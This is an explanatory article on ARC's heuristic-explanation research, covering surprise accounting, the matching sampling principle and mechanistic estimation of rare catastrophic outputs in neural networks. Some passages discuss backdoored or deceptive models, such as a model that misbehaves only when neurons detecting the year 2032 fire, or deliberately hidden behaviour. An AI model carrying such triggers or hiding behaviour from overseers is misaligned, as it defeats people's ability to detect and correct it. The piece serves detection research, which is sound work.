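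ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the proofs, objects to proof as a standard mainly because a proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. It is also generally hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, the digits of π look random, and everybody expects a tenth of them to be zeros, but nobody has proved it. The same is true of the outputs of some cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data until it looks random.

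Gross and colleagues are less pessimistic. They take a loose bound as a sign that researchers don't yet understand the model well enough, and expect bounds to improve as interpretability does. They may be right about some parts of a network. For example, they couldn't find a way to check the part of these transformers that copies a number to the output using little computation, and they think this is partly because they don't know how it works. Their view is less convincing for the leftovers. If these are noise, a researcher who describes them as noise has arguably understood them, but the explanation still produces a loose bound.

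### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

A mathematician who can't prove how often zeros occur in π can still give a sensible estimate. The method is to assume that there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to make this kind of reasoning precise. Its basic rule concerns two quantities X and Y about whose relationship we know nothing:

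E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

The presumption of independence is the default assumption that quantities are independent unless we know of a reason they are related. An argument that uses it is a heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof, such an argument is defeasible, meaning that we may have to revise its conclusion after noticing something new.

Their first example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, and so infinitely many in all. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for pairs that differ by 1, which is far too high because one number in each pair is even. Pointing this out adds a new argument, which lowers the estimate to almost nothing.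 For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

A small circuit shows how such a correction works. Take three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the circuit compute

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

Each bracket equals 1 with probability 1/4. Treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the whole circuit. But x₂ appears in both brackets. If the first bracket equals 1, x₂ must be 1, so the second bracket depends only on x₃ and equals 1 with probability 1/2. The corrected estimate is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is exact because only one of the eight inputs makes the circuit output 1.

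Treating all gates as independent can also give an estimate that is too high. In a slightly larger circuit that Christiano and colleagues analyse, it gives 30/64, or about 47%, while the true probability is 25%, again because two gates share an input.

Christiano and colleagues want a general algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. It would always return a number, starting from a default when there are no arguments, whereas a proof checker establishes nothing until it receives a valid proof. They want its estimate for a sum to equal the sum of its estimates for the terms. It should also accept anything that has been proved, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change its estimates. They know of no estimator with all these properties. Their best attempt takes advice about which correlations in a circuit to track,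 but it sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we know nothing else, so we estimate their sum at 0. Somebody then proves that A = 1, and we raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and our new estimate is further from it than the old one. Someone can therefore usually mislead an estimator by choosing which true facts to mention.

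The presumption can fail badly even when no one is trying to mislead. Applied to the equation a³ + b³ = c³, it predicts that positive whole-number solutions almost certainly exist, but there are none. The simple argument treats each possible solution as independent of the others, whereas a formula generates every large solution from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Finding this connection took considerable mathematical insight. Someone who relies on a heuristic explanation of a neural network has to hope that no similar connection has been overlooked.

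ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, without having to rule out every other structure that could exist. Interpretability researchers already do this informally. When they find that one neuron in an image model detects curves and feeds into another curve detector, they assume that no third neuron cancels the signal unless someone finds one. To prove that none does, they would need to check every other neuron.

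### The same transformer without a proof

The two approaches can be compared on the transformers that pick the largest number. While visiting ARC, Wu (2024) developed a heuristic estimator for this kind of model, described in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that its estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the lower bounds from the proofs.

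The two results are not quite comparable, because Wu estimates the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer, while Gross and colleagues count how often the model ranks the correct answer first. Wu also leaves out inputs in which a number occurs twice, which removes about 9% of inputs when each has four numbers between 0 and 63.

A more basic difference is that a proved accuracy of 95.31% may be lower than the true figure but can't be higher, while a heuristic estimate can be wrong in either direction with no sign that it is wrong. This hardly matters for a model that can be run on every input, but ARC is interested in models for which nobody can do that.

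### Counting surprises

Without proofs, one can no longer grade an explanation by the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. ARC proposed surprise accounting as a replacement. The question is how surprising the model's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin have a surprise of 10 bits. The first term measures how much about the model had to turn out a certain way, for no apparent reason, for the explanation to apply. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be given the explanation. The two terms correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but they can be added because both are in bits.

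ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight inputs. The top half combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left, which takes seven gates. The bottom half does the same with the same inputs and another seven gates. A final OR gate combines the two values. Some connections also contain a NOT gate. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

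| What one has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE on each input | Surprise left over | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE. Getting TRUE 256 times in a row is then worth 256 bits.

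The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR and not an AND, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been either. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits, which is less than half of the original total.

The next step is to compare the NOT gates in the two halves, which have 15 pairs of corresponding connections. In the 8 pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In the other 7, either both have one or neither does. This pattern adds another 15 bits.

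The pattern means that corresponding values in the two halves tend to be opposites. At the start they always are, so their correlation is −1. In each later layer, the values remain opposites if one half has an AND where the other has an OR, but the relationship disappears on average if both have the same gate. Nobody has noticed a pattern in the gates yet, so we treat the two cases as equally likely, and the correlation halves with each layer, to −0.5, then −0.25, and finally −0.125 at the two inputs of the last gate.

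The circuit outputs FALSE only if both of these inputs are FALSE. If they were independent, the probability of that would be 0.25. The correlation reduces it by 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.03125, so the probability of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. The remaining surprise falls by 15.08 bits. Stating the observation takes 15 bits, so the net saving is only 0.08 bits.

The last step uses the fact that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it means that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, so the output is certain to be TRUE. The total is 23 bits.

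In this example the final explanation is also a proof, but an explanation doesn't have to be one. If the circuit were a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect the best explanation to treat its output as random.

### When an explanation is complete

ARC built the circuit, so it knows that no explanation has fewer than 23 bits, barring a coincidence among the gates it chose at random. Those gates make up the top half, and ARC then added the exact opposite of the top half as the bottom half. For a random circuit of the same shape to show the same pattern, 23 two-way choices would have to come out right: the final gate, 15 pairs of connections and 7 pairs of gates. The chance of that is 2⁻²³, or about one in 8.4 million.

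More generally, ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, which can also be measured in bits. Someone who tries 1,024 random circuits and keeps the one that outputs TRUE most often has applied 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 = 2¹⁰. If the total surprise matches the optimisation, the selection accounts for all of the apparent coincidence, and there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If the total surprise is larger, the explanation is missing something. For example, someone who had noticed only the final OR gate would have 107 bits of surprise against 23 bits of selection, and could conclude that much more remained to be discovered.

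This gives "full understanding" a definition that doesn't depend on whether anybody feels they have understood. It is harder to apply to a trained network, because training adjusts the parameters step by step instead of choosing among random networks, and it isn't obvious how many bits that amounts to. ARC expects that one would have to look for the explanation while the model is being trained, in order to keep track of how training shaped it. (ARC's later analysis of a trained network with 10 parameters came to about 40 bits.)

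By the same comparison, a lookup table, which is a plain list of inputs and outputs, can be an explanation. For the Boolean circuit, a table of all 256 outputs leaves nothing unexplained, but the table itself takes 256 bits, exactly as many as having no explanation. The table is a very poor explanation because a 23-bit one exists.

When a network has memorised its training data, an explanation can meet ARC's standard without helping anyone predict what the network will do with new inputs. Suppose a network has been trained to reproduce 1,000 yes-or-no image labels assigned by coin toss, much like the image classifiers that learned shuffled labels. Getting every label right takes 1,000 bits of selection, and a table of the labels is also 1,000 bits long. Because the labels have no pattern, no shorter explanation of the network's success is likely to exist, so the table meets ARC's standard.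 But it doesn't help anyone predict how the network will label the next image. Total surprise scores an explanation of one stated fact about a model, and here that fact concerns only the 1,000 training images.

### What counts as a surprise

These bit counts depend on which gates the circuit could have contained. Noticing the final OR gate takes 1 bit only because ARC assumed that each gate was either an AND or an OR. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs. If the final gate could have been any of them, noticing it would take 4 bits, and so would the observation about each of the 7 pairs of gates. The full explanation would then take 8 × 4 + 15 = 47 bits instead of 23.

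In this case the conclusion would be the same, because 47 is still far below 256. Small differences are less robust. If only a quarter of the connections in a typical circuit contained a NOT gate, instead of half, the pattern of NOT gates would take about 16.1 bits instead of 15, and the total for that explanation would rise from 107.17 to 108.24. It would then be worse than the explanation that includes only the final OR gate. Someone who searched for explanations one improvement at a time might discard the NOT pattern and never reach the complete explanation.

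Readers raised this problem when ARC discussed its proposal on the forum LessWrong. One asked why the OR gate counted as only 1 bit, when the explanation also has to specify which gate it describes. ARC replied that the figure came from a somewhat arbitrary decision to consider only AND and OR gates. Its calculation assumes a "reference class", here the set of circuits of this shape with randomly chosen gates and NOTs. ARC acknowledged that this arbitrary choice was an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise, and that a paper it was preparing would not resolve the core issue. It also wanted to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or use ones that don't correspond to any exact probabilities, which makes it even harder to agree on a count.

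Another reader asked how this differs from minimum description length, an established method that selects the model with the shortest combined description of itself and the data. ARC replied that the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, minimum description length would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit is the simplest model of the data, but it doesn't explain why the actual circuit also always outputs TRUE.

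A third question was how to apply this to a claim that nobody has verified. In the example, we already knew that the circuit always outputs TRUE, because someone had tried every input. With a large model, we want to know whether it will never do some harmful thing, and nobody knows that in advance. ARC suggested starting from a weaker claim that sampling can support, such as that the behaviour occurs less than once in a million runs, then finding the explanation of that claim with the least surprise and using it to estimate the actual probability. Someone who knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE for at least 99% of inputs would probably arrive at the same 23-bit explanation, and could deduce from it that the output is always TRUE. For a large network, the method depends on the best explanation of ordinary behaviour also covering the rare cases, and a behaviour that someone has deliberately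 hidden might need a separate explanation.

*Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, written by someone who spent about three months at ARC, rejects the agenda behind these ideas. ARC's stated aim was a single language that combines statistical arguments, such as the presumption of independence, with chains of logic. The paper calls this a motte-and-bailey, an ambitious claim whose defenders retreat to a modest one when challenged. Part of the criticism is easy to understand, because each example in this section depends on a person seeing which connections mattered, and the general estimator meant to replace that judgement did not exist when ARC proposed it.

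ARC said in the forum discussion that it was also considering objectives other than surprise accounting. It has since moved from counting bits to measuring the squared error of the estimates an explanation makes possible.

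## Estimating a quantity better than sampling at the same cost

Under ARC's current criterion, an explanation of the mail filter is good if using it gives a more accurate estimate of a target quantity than sampling does with the same amount of computation. Nobody has to find the explanation convincing, because only the estimate's error matters.

According to Hilton (2025) in *Low probability estimation*, ARC made the change because its researchers, despite some progress with surprise accounting, found it hard to say why an explanation needed few bits of surprise. An explanation that leads to better estimates, by contrast, has an obvious use. ARC still uses surprise accounting to decide whether it has fully understood a model. For practical purposes, according to its *AlgZoo*, ARC now looks at mean squared error for a given compute budget, which it generally considers the easier standard to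 meet.

The conjecture behind this criterion, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle, is that some mechanistic estimator, given suitable advice, has a mean squared error no larger than that of sampling at every compute budget. The advice is the explanation, and "mechanistic" means roughly that the estimator deduces its answer from the model's structure. If a model has to choose between ten numbers, for example, one could estimate its accuracy at 10% before doing any analysis. ARC counts this as a mechanistic estimate, but a very crude one.

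### A catastrophe that requires three conditions

ARC illustrates the advantage of knowing a model's structure with a catastrophe detector that marks an output as catastrophic only if three conditions are all true. Each is true for one input in a million. Someone has studied the model, the detector and the input distribution closely enough to work out that the conditions are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

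10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. Estimating the three rates separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in total.

The figure of 3 million runs is a little optimistic. In a million runs, a given condition appears once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it never appears. The product of the three estimates is zero unless every condition appears at least once, which has a probability of only 0.63³, or 25%. With 100 million runs per condition, or 300 million in all, the relative error is 10% for each rate and about 17% for the product. Reaching the same accuracy by sampling the catastrophe directly would still take about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs, a hundred billion times as many.

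This estimate is only valid if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Checking all three conditions on the same million inputs would probably reveal this, because any input that met one would meet all three. A partial overlap is much harder to notice. If there is a 1% chance that the other two conditions are true when one is, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁸, ten billion times the estimate. But a million runs would most likely show each condition about once, on different inputs. Sampling on this scale therefore can't establish independence, which has to be derived from how the model, the detector and the inputs work.

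Hilton describes a similar case in which nobody has an example of the catastrophe. Three of a model's neurons each detect a different sign that the year is 2032, such as the name of the president, and the model behaves well until all three are active at once. Someone who sees this in the weights can estimate how likely the bad behaviour is without finding documents that would trigger it.

ARC wants to use estimates like these in training. One process would search for input distributions on which catastrophes are likely, while another would adjust the model to make them less likely. Both would require repeated estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and sampling is far too slow for that if catastrophes are rare.

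### The principle as a formula

ARC's first attempt at a formal statement concerns a model M_θ that maps strings of n bits to numbers, where M is the network's architecture and θ is its parameters. The catastrophe detector counts as part of M_θ, so the output can be 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is the average output E_x[M_θ(x)] over uniformly random inputs x. Because real inputs don't look like random bits, M_θ can begin with a generator that turns random bits into, say, realistic messages.

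For every architecture M, there is an estimator G such that for all parameters θ, there is advice π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O((1/ε²) · Time(M_θ)), where Time(M_θ) is the time one run of the model takes.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

The tolerance ε sets how much time the estimator gets, which is enough to run the model on about 1/ε² random inputs. The mean squared error of sampling is the variance divided by the number of runs. With 1/ε² runs, this equals ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)], the limit in the second requirement. If ε = 0.01, the estimator gets the time of about 10,000 runs, and its error for the mail filter may be at most 0.08 percentage points, the error the head of IT would typically get by sampling 10,000 messages.

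The O in the time limit means "up to a constant factor", so an estimator that always takes ten times as long as sampling still counts as matching it. The statement introduces the estimator before the parameters, so a single algorithm has to work for every network with a given architecture. The advice comes after the parameters but before ε, so it may differ between networks but has to be the same for every budget.

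ARC limits the length of the advice mainly because it hopes to learn the advice alongside the parameters and wants both to be equally fast to update. It also thinks this much advice should be enough, because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain much more structure than its own size without repetition.

The error limit is easy to meet for rare events because, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, a guess of zero is already very accurate in absolute terms. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, answering zero meets the limit until the budget reaches about 10¹⁸ runs. An estimator that only matches sampling can therefore be useless for telling a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk, which requires a much smaller error than the principle allows.

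### What "mechanistic" rules out

Random sampling meets the time limit without any advice, and on average it meets the error limit exactly. With only those two requirements, the principle would be trivially true, so its content depends on the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. Hilton says that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most cases and that few borderline cases remain, but that they can't yet state a definition other people could apply.

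Sampling relies on induction, while mechanistic estimation relies on deduction. Someone who samples a model and gets large outputs assumes that whatever made them large will also affect the outputs they haven't seen, even if they don't know what it was. A mechanistic estimator may generalise from one input to another only if it has identified the cause.

ARC gives an extreme example. Suppose the advice suggests that a model's average output is 0 and contains nothing else of use. The estimator runs the model on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return

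(100 × 1 + (2ⁿ − 100) × 0) / 2ⁿ = 100/2ⁿ,

because it has found out what the model does on 100 inputs and has no structural evidence about the others. For n = 20, the estimate is about 0.0001.

If the model outputs 1 for every input, this estimate is very inaccurate, while sampling would be exactly right after one run. The outputs have zero variance, so the error limit is also zero, and a mechanistic estimator can match sampling only by being exactly right. The principle therefore implies that whenever a model always gives the same output, there is short advice from which an estimator can deduce this. An example is the 23-bit explanation of the Boolean circuit that always outputs TRUE. ARC believes that such explanations exist in general, but the estimator may not return 1 until it receives the explanation.

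Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also says that there is no clear definition, but offers a rule: never assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen. The rule applies to a model's components as well as to its outputs. He gives four conclusions that it forbids:

- A model had a low loss on 100 random inputs, so its average loss is low.
- A neuron in layer 6 and one in layer 8 were correlated on 100 inputs, so they are correlated in general.
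- The two neurons were correlated on 100 samples from a distribution for layer 4 that someone had calculated from the weights, so they are correlated in general.
- Someone constructed a very complicated object from the model by mechanistic means and took 100 samples from it, so the average of the samples is the object's true average.

Without the last two, a method could qualify by doing a little analysis at the start and then sampling as usual. By this rule, the estimate for the three-condition catastrophe is only partly mechanistic, because someone deduced that the conditions were independent but used sampling to measure how often each occurs. ARC notes that understanding the conditions themselves might improve the estimate further.

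Winer favours such a strict rule because harmful behaviour can result from how a model's parts interact. No single neuron can deceive anyone, but that doesn't make it safe to analyse a model one neuron at a time. He wants to break the model into parts that are simple and can't combine to produce a bad outcome. Many of ARC's estimates are therefore sums of terms that ARC has no reason to think are correlated.

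### Choosing what to examine at random

ARC suggests a rule of thumb that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling, but admits that this isn't entirely correct. An example from Winer shows why. He asks what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 4 = 2 × 2 has two and 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The quantity to estimate is the average

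S = (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(2³⁰)) / 2³⁰,

which is zero if exactly half of the numbers have an even number of prime factors.

To estimate S by sampling, one picks m numbers at random, adds up their values of λ and divides by m. A mechanistic estimator can start by assuming that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values for different numbers are unrelated, which makes its first estimate of S zero. If it then calculates λ for m numbers, it adds up the results and divides by 2³⁰ instead of m, because these values are no evidence about the rest.

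Suppose the m numbers are 1 to 8. Three of them (1, 4 and 6) have an even number of prime factors, since 1 has none, and the other five have an odd number, so the values add up to −2. Treating these numbers as a sample gives an estimate of −0.25, which implies that 37.5% of all numbers have an even number of prime factors. The mechanistic estimate is −2/2³⁰, or about −0.000000002, which implies that almost exactly half do.

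The estimator could also have picked the eight numbers at random. The estimate would still be mechanistic as long as it didn't treat the other numbers as similar to those eight.

If the values of λ behave like coin tosses, S would typically be about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, so the mechanistic estimate of zero would be as accurate as sampling a billion numbers. But Winer points out that the estimate could be very inaccurate, since nobody has proved that the values are unrelated. ARC thinks that if they are related, some argument explains how, and someone could give the estimator that argument as advice.

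Other methods are easier to classify. Importance sampling still counts as sampling, and covariance propagation counts as mechanistic because it approximates the activations in each layer by a multivariate normal distribution, which it calculates from the previous layer's distribution and the weights. Covariance propagation doesn't need advice, but when there isn't enough time to calculate every covariance, advice could help by specifying which ones matter.

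### Measuring the inputs

Winer makes an exception for real data: one may learn about the inputs from samples, as long as one's understanding of the model is mechanistic. Nobody can deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people ask it about homework or relationships, so that has to be measured. He thinks this is safe because training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, whereas the process that generates the data hasn't been optimised in this way.

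Calculating a quantity from an explanation of a model can be more accurate than estimating it by running samples through the model. Suppose a model flags every number above 3, and its inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown centre. The centre is in fact 0, so the model flags 0.135% of inputs. If we run the model on 1,000 inputs and count the flags, our estimate of that share has a relative error of about 86%. If we instead use the same inputs to estimate the centre to within about 0.03, and then calculate what share of the curve lies above 3, the relative error is only about 10%. Counting flags would take nearly 70 times as many inputs to be as accurate.

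The mean squared error still falls in inverse proportion to the number of inputs, as in sampling, but it is much smaller throughout. The improvement depends on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve, and nobody knows the distribution of something like a company's mail that way. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on such problems so far.

### Advice that contains the answer

ARC's first statement of the principle has an obvious flaw, because an estimator can satisfy it without any explanation. The advice can be the target quantity itself, say "0.006", which the estimator then copies. This meets the time and error limits for every budget.

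To fix this, ARC requires the estimator to answer many questions about the model. Someone who understands a model's structure should be able to estimate all sorts of quantities as well as sampling does, provided that nobody picks the questions to be as hard as possible. ARC therefore splits the model's input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The estimator receives a random context that was unknown when the advice was written, and has to estimate the average output over x for that context. The limits on time and on the length of the advice stay the same, but the error limit becomes

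E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The left side is the estimator's squared error and the right side is the mean squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs, both averaged over contexts. ARC endorses this version.

In the mail filter, the context could be the sender and x the rest of the message. Suppose the filter blocks half of the messages from half of the senders and none from the others, so it blocks 25% overall. Advice that gave only this overall figure would lead to an error of 25 percentage points for every sender, which is a squared error of 0.0625. The variance is 0.25 for the senders it sometimes blocks and 0 for the others, so it averages 0.125. With a budget of 100 runs, the limit is therefore 0.125/100 = 0.00125, and the squared error from using the overall figure is 50 times as large.

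The advice could instead list the answer for each sender, so the repair works only if there are many more contexts than the advice has room for. If contexts are 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ of them, far too many for advice about as long as the parameters. With only a few hundred contexts, the list would fit and the cheat would work again.

ARC asks for accuracy on average over contexts because accuracy in every context would be too strict a requirement. A context could be a program that the model runs on x. Advice written before the program was chosen can't explain it, and nobody expects an estimator to handle the hardest possible program without help.

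### Why one good estimate proves little

An estimate can also be right by luck. One of the small networks in ARC's AlgZoo collection has 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. Someone who guessed 95% would have a squared error of 0.003², or 0.000009. Sampling would need about 5,000 runs (0.953 × 0.047 / 0.000009) to get its mean squared error that low, so the guess, which took no computation, would seem to beat thousands of runs.

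ARC therefore judges a method by its average error over many networks. The better way to get these networks is to train the same architecture repeatedly from different random seeds (the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and other random choices during training). This takes a lot of compute, so ARC also suggests adding random noise to the weights of one trained network and averaging the error over the noisy copies. The noise has to be strong enough to change the accuracy significantly, for example from 60% in some copies to 95% in others, so that a fixed guess of 95% does badly.

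### Paying for the advice

According to the main version of the principle, good advice exists for every network, but that alone is not much help because people may be unable to find it. Hilton gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. There may be no efficient way to tell from the finished weights whether a model has a backdoor, but an estimator could still calculate the probability of the bad behaviour once someone had pointed the backdoor out.

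ARC addresses this by producing the advice while the model is being trained and limiting the computation allowed for it. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a training algorithm turns a random seed s into parameters θ. An explaining algorithm receives the same seed, so it can follow every step of the training, and produces the advice π. Its running time may be at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error limit is the same as before, except that both sides are now averaged over seeds as well as contexts. The main version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited computation, so the training algorithm can select the worst possible parameters and the explaining algorithm the best possible advice.

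Winer gives another reason to observe training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could be scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. Someone who had recorded each piece of structure as training added it would avoid this problem.

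The form of the advice is still an open question. In the formal conjecture, it can be any string of bits. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests updating it with every training step. The advice might specify which complicated relationships between activations an estimator must track, or it might describe a distribution with enough structure that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. ARC doubts that the second idea works quite as stated.

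If finding the advice takes as much computation as finding the parameters did, producing the model takes twice as much computation in total. ARC considers this increase small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. But the estimator's time limit excludes the computation used to find the advice, so the estimator and sampling use equal computation only once the advice exists. Suppose that training a model takes as much computation as ten trillion runs. Sampling can estimate one ordinary figure, such as the share of mail that a filter blocks, with a tiny fraction of that computation, so finding the advice for that estimate alone would be wasteful. The advice is worth finding if the event is too rare to show up even in ten trillion runs, or if the advice can be reused for many estimates.

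None of these versions requires the estimator to check that the advice is true, and ARC thinks this is acceptable. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's average is high by luck, so there is no structure that would prove it. The explaining algorithm has access to the selection process and can describe it in the advice, but the estimator has no quick way to confirm the description. In this version, the guarantee comes from averaging over seeds rather than from checking the advice.

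One could require advice that the estimator can verify, but the estimator would then need more time. If someone picks the most extreme of 2ᵏ random networks, its squared deviation from the expected average is on the order of k times the usual value. ARC would therefore multiply the time limit by the number of bits in the parameters. For a model with billions of parameters, the estimator would be billions of times slower, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

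### Why the conjecture is only about matching

Some of a model's behaviour may have no explanation, so the principle only requires an estimator to match sampling, even though knowing the structure gave a huge advantage in the example with three conditions.

ARC considers a Boolean circuit with 100 input bits. A simple calculation suggests that it outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true figure is about 49%. Detecting this difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. One possible cause of the difference is that several gates share the same inputs, as in the small circuit where x₂ appeared in both brackets. An estimator given this fact as advice can correct its calculation without running the circuit.

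Alternatively, the output may depend only on the first 10 input bits, with 49% of their 1,024 possible combinations producing a 1. Advice can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but there is no deeper reason for the 49%. The estimator has to run the circuit on as many of the 1,024 combinations as it has time for and assume that half of the rest produce a 1.

We can calculate how much this helps if a coin toss originally decided the output for each combination. After m combinations, the estimator's mean squared error is (1,024 − m)/(4 × 1,024²), while sampling's is about 1/(4m). The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

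| Runs | Mechanistic estimate | Sampling | Ratio of mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 | 12.5 | 65 |
| 128 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 9 |
| 512 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 960 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 1.6 | – |

With few runs, the mechanistic estimate is much better than sampling because it starts from the fact that the answer is close to half. With 1,024 runs, it is exact. In between, its advantage shrinks to a factor of four. ARC expects many models to have a range of budgets like this, where the time allowed is a substantial fraction of the time needed to work through all the unexplained randomness. A principle that covers every model and budget can therefore guarantee little more than that mechanistic estimates match sampling.

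ARC expects that an estimator which matches sampling everywhere will do far better than sampling on models with a lot of structure, such as trained networks. This expectation isn't part of the principle, but ARC's plan for preventing catastrophes depends on it, because for rare events an estimator that only matches sampling is no better than one that always answers zero.

### Broader and narrower versions

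The tolerance ε is almost unnecessary. ARC considers a new model that runs the original on m random inputs and outputs the average. The new model has the same expected output and 1/m of the variance, but takes m times as long to run. An estimator that matches one run of the new model therefore matches m runs of the original. The versions with and without ε are not fully equivalent, because a single estimator would have to work for every m.

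The principle can also be stated for computer programs instead of networks, with each program stopped after a million steps. A single estimator, given advice, would have to work for every program. Solving this case would solve all the others, because any network can be rewritten as a program only a fixed amount longer. ARC also considers random programs without advice. The estimator would have to find any structure by itself, and its answers would have to become accurate for every program as it got more time. ARC calls this claim "arguably bold".

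The formula compares the estimator with plain sampling, but ARC's researchers sometimes consider stronger requirements. Hilton says that in the strongest forms they are considering, the estimator has to outperform any sampling method, including importance sampling. Wu and colleagues go further and conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with access to the model's training history can match any estimation procedure. They acknowledge that this is a strong claim, since it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies. Their intuition is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly.

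Winer states a narrower version, in which the estimator has to match sampling on average over random networks of a given architecture. In the formula, the weights become the context c and θ is empty, so there is nothing for advice to describe. This version leaves out everything that training adds to a network, but every network starts with random weights. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and updating the advice after each training step is the inductive step.

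## Results on networks with random weights and on rare outputs

ARC has both proofs and measurements for its base case, networks whose weights are still random. Wu and colleagues estimated the average output of such networks without running them on any input. For wide networks with few layers, their estimates were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation.

The input to these networks is a list of n numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Each hidden layer multiplies the list by an n × n matrix of weights and applies ReLU, and a final matrix produces n outputs. The weights are independent normal numbers with variance 2/n, which keeps the activations about the same size from layer to layer. The target is the average of each output over all inputs.

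These averages differ from one network to the next. Their mean across all possible weights is zero, because each final weight is as likely to be negative as positive, but zero is wrong for almost every individual network. A method therefore has to work out the averages from the weights it is given.

### Following a distribution through the network

The method, cumulant propagation, summarises the activations in a layer by a set of numbers called cumulants, then calculates how the next layer changes them. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three activations is the average product of their deviations from their means. For a single activation, it measures how lopsided the distribution is. Cumulants above the second order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations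 are from normal.

The user chooses the highest order to track, K. With K = 2, the method works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. Multiply by the weights W. The means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply ReLU. Treat each neuron's value as normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its new mean is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a point and φ is the curve's height there. A similar formula gives the new variance. For two different neurons, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first is positive and by the probability that the second is.
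4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, then multiply the means by the final weights. The result is the estimate.

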